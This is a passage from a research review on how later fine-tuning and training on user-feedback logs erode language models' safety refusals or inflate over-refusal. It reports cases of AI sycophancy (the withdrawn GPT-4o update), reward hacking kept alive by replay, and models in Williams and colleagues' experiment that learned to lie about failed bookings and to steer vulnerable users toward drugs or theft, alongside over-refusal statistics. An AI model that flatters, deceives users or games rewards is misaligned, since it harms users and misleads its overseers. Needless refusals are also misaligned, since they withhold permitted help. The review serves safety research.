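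Math scores are a poor substitute for refusal tests because refusals can weaken while the math score still looks normal, as they did in several of the models that learned from other models' solutions. This is a greater risk than collapse. A collapsed model may well stop refusing properly too, but a developer would notice the collapse and discard the model. Researchers could check for weakened refusals by repeating the lag test, stopping every run at the same math accuracy before any collapse, and then giving each model harmful requests.

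Replay could also reinforce reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues stored every answer that an automatic checker accepted. If a coding model cheated to pass its tests, the same filter would store the cheating answer as a success, and replay would reinforce it throughout the next run. An age limit would eventually remove that answer from a buffer, but the model might keep producing new ones if the checker still accepted them.

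### Stored safety examples during later fine-tuning

Stored safety examples can protect a model during fine-tuning in two ways. The model can learn the stored answers, or it can learn to keep the token probabilities it had before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026).

They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 from WildJailbreak. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembled a jailbreak with a helpful answer. They chose only prompts that the original model already handled correctly. The loss was

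L = CE(task answers) + β · CE(stored answers) + α · MSE(current logits, old logits).

CE is the usual fine-tuning loss. MSE is the mean squared difference between the current and original models' logits on the stored answers, where logits are the scores a model converts into token probabilities. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

The table shows results averaged over three task orders. It reports harmful answers as the attack success rate (ASR) on 240 HarmBench requests. The over-refusal columns give the share of harmless requests refused in XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-hard.

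| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% / 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% / 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% / 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% / 11.1% |
| Plus stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% / 77.2% |
| Plus old logits | 46.7% | 7.9% / 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% / 74.9% |
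| Plus both | 7.1% | 17.3% / 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% / 72.3% |

Fine-tuning on the new tasks alone eroded safety in both models in all six possible task orders, but the amount depended heavily on the order. The attack success rate against Llama was 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

Training on the stored answers reduced the rate of harmful answers to far below its starting level. It therefore amounted to a new round of safety training, beyond just preventing forgetting. It also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in the harder set.

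Matching the old logits kept both models close to their original behavior, good and bad. Mistral still answered almost half the harmful requests, and Llama went back to refusing three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. When logit matching was combined with the stored answers, Mistral gave more harmful answers than with the stored answers alone but refused somewhat fewer harmless requests.

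All four versions scored similarly on the new tasks, so neither the erosion nor the extra refusals could be seen in those scores. The same contrast between learning stored answers and matching old logits appeared with other random seeds and, for one order of the tasks, with Gemma 2 9B. The tests used fixed requests, so they don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

The logits come from the model's own earlier version, whereas the stored answers come from WildJailbreak. The stored answers gave the strongest protection, although the two methods also use different losses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recorded the original model's own answers to the stored prompts but used them only to choose the prompts. Training on those answers would test whether a model's own old refusals protect it with less over-refusal, as Bilibili reported for its small chat model.

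The model's internal activations suggest that training on stored answers and matching old logits preserve refusals in different ways. Earlier research found that refusals in many chat models depend mainly on a single direction in their activations, and that removing it stops most refusals. In Llama, removing this direction eliminated 71% of refusals after training with the old logits, about the same share as before fine-tuning, but only 6% after training on the stored answers. The stored answers may have taught Llama a partly new way to refuse instead of preserving the old one. The researchers caution that a direction in another layer could still account for those refusals.

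### Which examples to store

If over-refusal rises with the number of safety examples, choosing a few good ones helps. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (October 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added 50 to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 safety examples. They first tested 50 examples of one kind at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe but compliant answers to such requests, and better than either refusals of harmless requests or compliant answers to them.

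They then compared random examples with refusals spread evenly across categories of harm. The table gives the ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests.

| Examples added | Random | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection of safety examples helped most when there were about 150 of them. With 500 or more, a random sample probably covers most categories, and quantity matters more than selection. These figures compare finished models with each other, so they don't measure erosion. Pham and colleagues also found that adding too many safety examples made the model reject harmless questions.

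### Are refusals easy to learn and easy to overwrite?

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) offers an explanation for why refusals disappear so easily. Chat models give varied answers to ordinary requests but tend to refuse with a stock phrase. In two models, no five-word opening accounted for more than about 1% of answers to ordinary requests. For harmful requests, the most common opening accounted for over 20%, and half of Llama 3 8B's answers began with "I cannot provide information". The study calls such a refusal an outlier mode, a response that is improbable under the original model and nearly the same for every prompt.

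If this is right, learning to refuse should resemble memorizing any fixed sentence. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a natural response that explained the danger of the particular request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Both also produced gradient norms of 59 and 54, compared with 7 for the natural responses.

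To test how well safety lasts, they trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on 10,000 more harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers after the safety training and after the further training.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
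| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with the natural responses, but only Llama clearly lost less safety. Its rate of harmful answers rose by 26 points instead of 38. Mistral's rate rose by about 60 points either way, and Qwen's rose slightly more with the natural responses. For Mistral and Qwen, the natural responses helped mainly by making the models safer at the start.

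A second experiment gives better evidence that improbable answers are easier to forget. The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt from Alpaca 7B and used DPO, varying how they chose the preferred safe answer. When they chose the most probable safe answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 14.8% to 58.6% during later training on harmless data. When they chose the least probable ones, it rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. All the candidates came from the same model, so their source can't explain the difference, though their length and content might.

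This account explains only part of why stored examples protect a model. In these experiments, the later training contained no safety examples, and including 1,000 in the earlier round didn't prevent a large loss. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, including 500 in every round did prevent one. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests safety examples need to be present while the model learns the new task. If refusals are as easy to learn as to overwrite, a few stored examples could keep restoring them.

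However, ordinary forgetting would produce the same result, because any behavior that is rehearsed during training should survive better, whether or not it is an outlier. The account also doesn't easily explain the over-refusal that came with stored answers. Llama refused 9.2% of XSTest's harmless requests after safety training with fixed refusals and 9.6% after training with natural responses, although fixed refusals might be expected to spread to harmless requests more readily than responses tied to a particular danger. A more direct test would replay fixed refusals in one copy of a model and natural responses in another throughout the same later training.

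## Training on logs of user feedback

Chat companies also keep records of what users asked, what the model answered and how users reacted. Like the logs used for simulated agents, these records may contain answers from an older policy. They also contain users' judgments, and training on those can reward behavior that a constraint is meant to prevent.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

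- **April 24–25:** OpenAI released the update over two days, then monitored how people used it.
- **April 27:** It concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed the system prompt to limit the damage.
- **April 28:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **April 29 and May 2:** It published its two accounts.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write new answers and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

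OpenAI did not give the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the votes are added with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.78. If their weight is 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.04, although the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

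OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because their measures, like the training, included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model that won votes by flattering people would do well in both.

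### Old answers, unusual raters or a taste for agreement

OpenAI's explanation supports only one of three possible causes, that ratings reward agreement. OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. It calls this an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without that feedback.

Neither account lists the age of the data as a cause. The only mention of age is that the update included "fresher data", one of several changes that may have contributed together. OpenAI doesn't say what these data were. Users presumably voted on answers from earlier models, and a reward model trained on those votes could misjudge new answers. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned votes into rewards, and the answers it scored during training were new.

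OpenAI also doesn't say whether the people who vote are typical users. Evidence from Meta's chatbot suggests that rated conversations are unusual. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer. These reactions are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a chat.

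*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied praise and complaints in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users praised a model for answering a request that it should have refused.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that users reward harmful agreement. It examines over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model could distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgments and personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted on the model's words in ways they often regretted,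 so some of the harm may appear only after the vote.

These votes covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer. They also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. A developer can therefore use human preferences without passing on the full bias in raw votes, but this preference model did not remove the problem.

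### Training on users who reward harmful answers

Researchers had already produced a more extreme version of this problem with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B, which had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. Have the current model talk to simulated users about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or politics. The researchers prepared 128,000 openings across 28 narrower situations.
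2. Have another language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 as the user would.
3. Label the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad.
4. Train the model on these labels with KTO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need answers in pairs, then collect new conversations.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to take drugs or steal, and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. Its constraints weakened even though each round used conversations with the latest version of the model.

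In one experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage their harmful behavior, while behaving well with almost everyone else. So few users could have this much influence because keeping only the highest-scoring answers gives rare harmful ones a much larger share of the examples treated as good.

The model usually identified these users from a description of their character, but it could also do so from the conversation. When the researchers gave both kinds of user identical openings, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and 20% of those with the others.

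Adding general safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Stored refusals worked much better in the previous section's experiments, but the new tasks there did not reward harmful answers. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then tried to talk users out of booking.

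Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely moved despite the change, and adding safety data could improve them without making the model much safer with vulnerable users. But the experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful behavior. It shows that a model can learn to exploit such ratings. It doesn't show how often a model would learn this from real users' ratings.

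### Real reactions in the reward

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict which answers users would give a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). At each step, the model wrote four new answers and trained on the best.

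| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Safety violations | Refusals of harmless requests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The Love reward raised the rate of safety violations by about 1.3 points. Tripling its weight did not raise the rate further, and the report gives no margin of error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The report also gives no violation rate from before this training, so the difference could mean that safety eroded or that it improved by less.

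The rise in "bye" is clearer evidence that the model was exploiting the reward. Users often reacted to friendly farewells, and the version with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. The reward model also gave some valid refusals low scores because users rarely reward them. Filtering its training data for safety removed little of this bias.

In this experiment, the answers used to train the chatbot were new, and only the reactions used to train the reward model were old. On 5,000 conversations that took place after its training data ended, the reward model ranked a randomly chosen answer with a Love reaction above one without it 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in Love reactions. Old reactions can therefore predict what users will like, but this doesn't show that they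 measure safety well.

### Rewarding the message that wins

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences to study a more commercial kind of feedback. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote two sales pitches for each product, two campaign messages for each candidate and two social media posts for each news story. Twenty simulated people chose between the messages in each pair, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of them preferred.

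They then tested the models on new products, candidates and stories. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen: before / after | Llama: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% / 1.43% | 2.28% / 2.41% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% / 30.01% | 23.02% / 24.45% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% / 6.97% | 5.08% / 6.41% |
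| Encouraging unsafe behavior online | 1.60% / 1.69% | 0.98% / 1.24% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66% / 3.97% | 7.78% / 6.64% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, though some of the changes were small. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches increased from about nine to 15. A second method, which also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message, gave similar results overall.

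The audience's choices may not explain the whole increase. After training on the preferred messages, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no additional sales. The earlier forgetting experiments suggest that fine-tuning on a model's own fixed answers can also weaken its constraints. A useful control would have been another copy trained on messages chosen at random from the same pairs.

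### A few hundred complaints about refusals

Two studies of WildChat seem to disagree about whether complaints about refusals matter. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that even a few complaints about refusals can greatly affect a reward model.

Peng and colleagues used another language model to turn users' follow-up messages into satisfaction scores, then trained reward models on 186,000 rated answers. They found and corrected 572 cases in which users had complained about appropriate refusals. With these corrections, their 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of tests with sensitive requests. Without them, it did so in only 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer,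 rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

The 572 cases were only about 0.3% of the dataset. The conversations were equally old in both versions, so age can't explain the difference. The size of the effect may vary between runs. When the researchers left out both the correction of complaints and a separate step that found hidden praise, accuracy on sensitive requests was 39.7%, higher than when they left out only the correction. They measured the reward model's preferences, not the refusals of a chatbot trained with it.

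Training a chatbot directly on user reactions has produced mixed results. Liu and colleagues used KTO to make praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely in two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. On WildBench, a test based on difficult user requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral's score rose, especially with WildChat. The results show that raw feedback can be a poor guide to answer quality, but the researchers did not measure refusals or other safety constraints after training.

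### Testing old answers and new answers with one reward

The evidence suggests that feedback logs weaken safety constraints mainly because of what users reward, not because the answers are old. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, models learned harmful behavior from fresh conversations. Peng and colleagues changed how a reward model scored refusals without changing the age of its data. Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, but the effect they measured was small.

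The age of the logs could still add to the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, even among conversations on the same subject. They could not tell whether the model, the users or the people choosing to vote had changed. Any of these changes could make old votes less representative of current users. Training on old answers might also bring back mistakes that a model no longer makes.

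To separate the effect of old answers from the effect of feedback that favors agreement, researchers could train a chatbot on old answers in one run and new answers in another, scoring both with the same reward model. They would train the reward model on user ratings and freeze it, then use it to score logged answers from an earlier version of the chatbot and new answers from the version in training. Both runs would use the same prompts, training method and number of updates, and researchers would measure refusals and sycophancy before and after each run. Repeating both runs with a reward that does not favor agreement would show whether old answers weaken safety constraints without that bias.

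Peng and colleagues have run part of this comparison. They used one reward model to choose pairs for DPO from answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave either before training or as it trained. The average score on six general benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 58.6% with the old answers and to 62.6% with the fresh ones. They chose the fresh pairs from eight answers per prompt and the old pairs from four, so freshness may not explain the whole gain. None of the six benchmarks measured a safety constraint. If the reward favors flattery, training on fresh answers could even make the model less safe, because the model can keep finding new ways to earn the reward.
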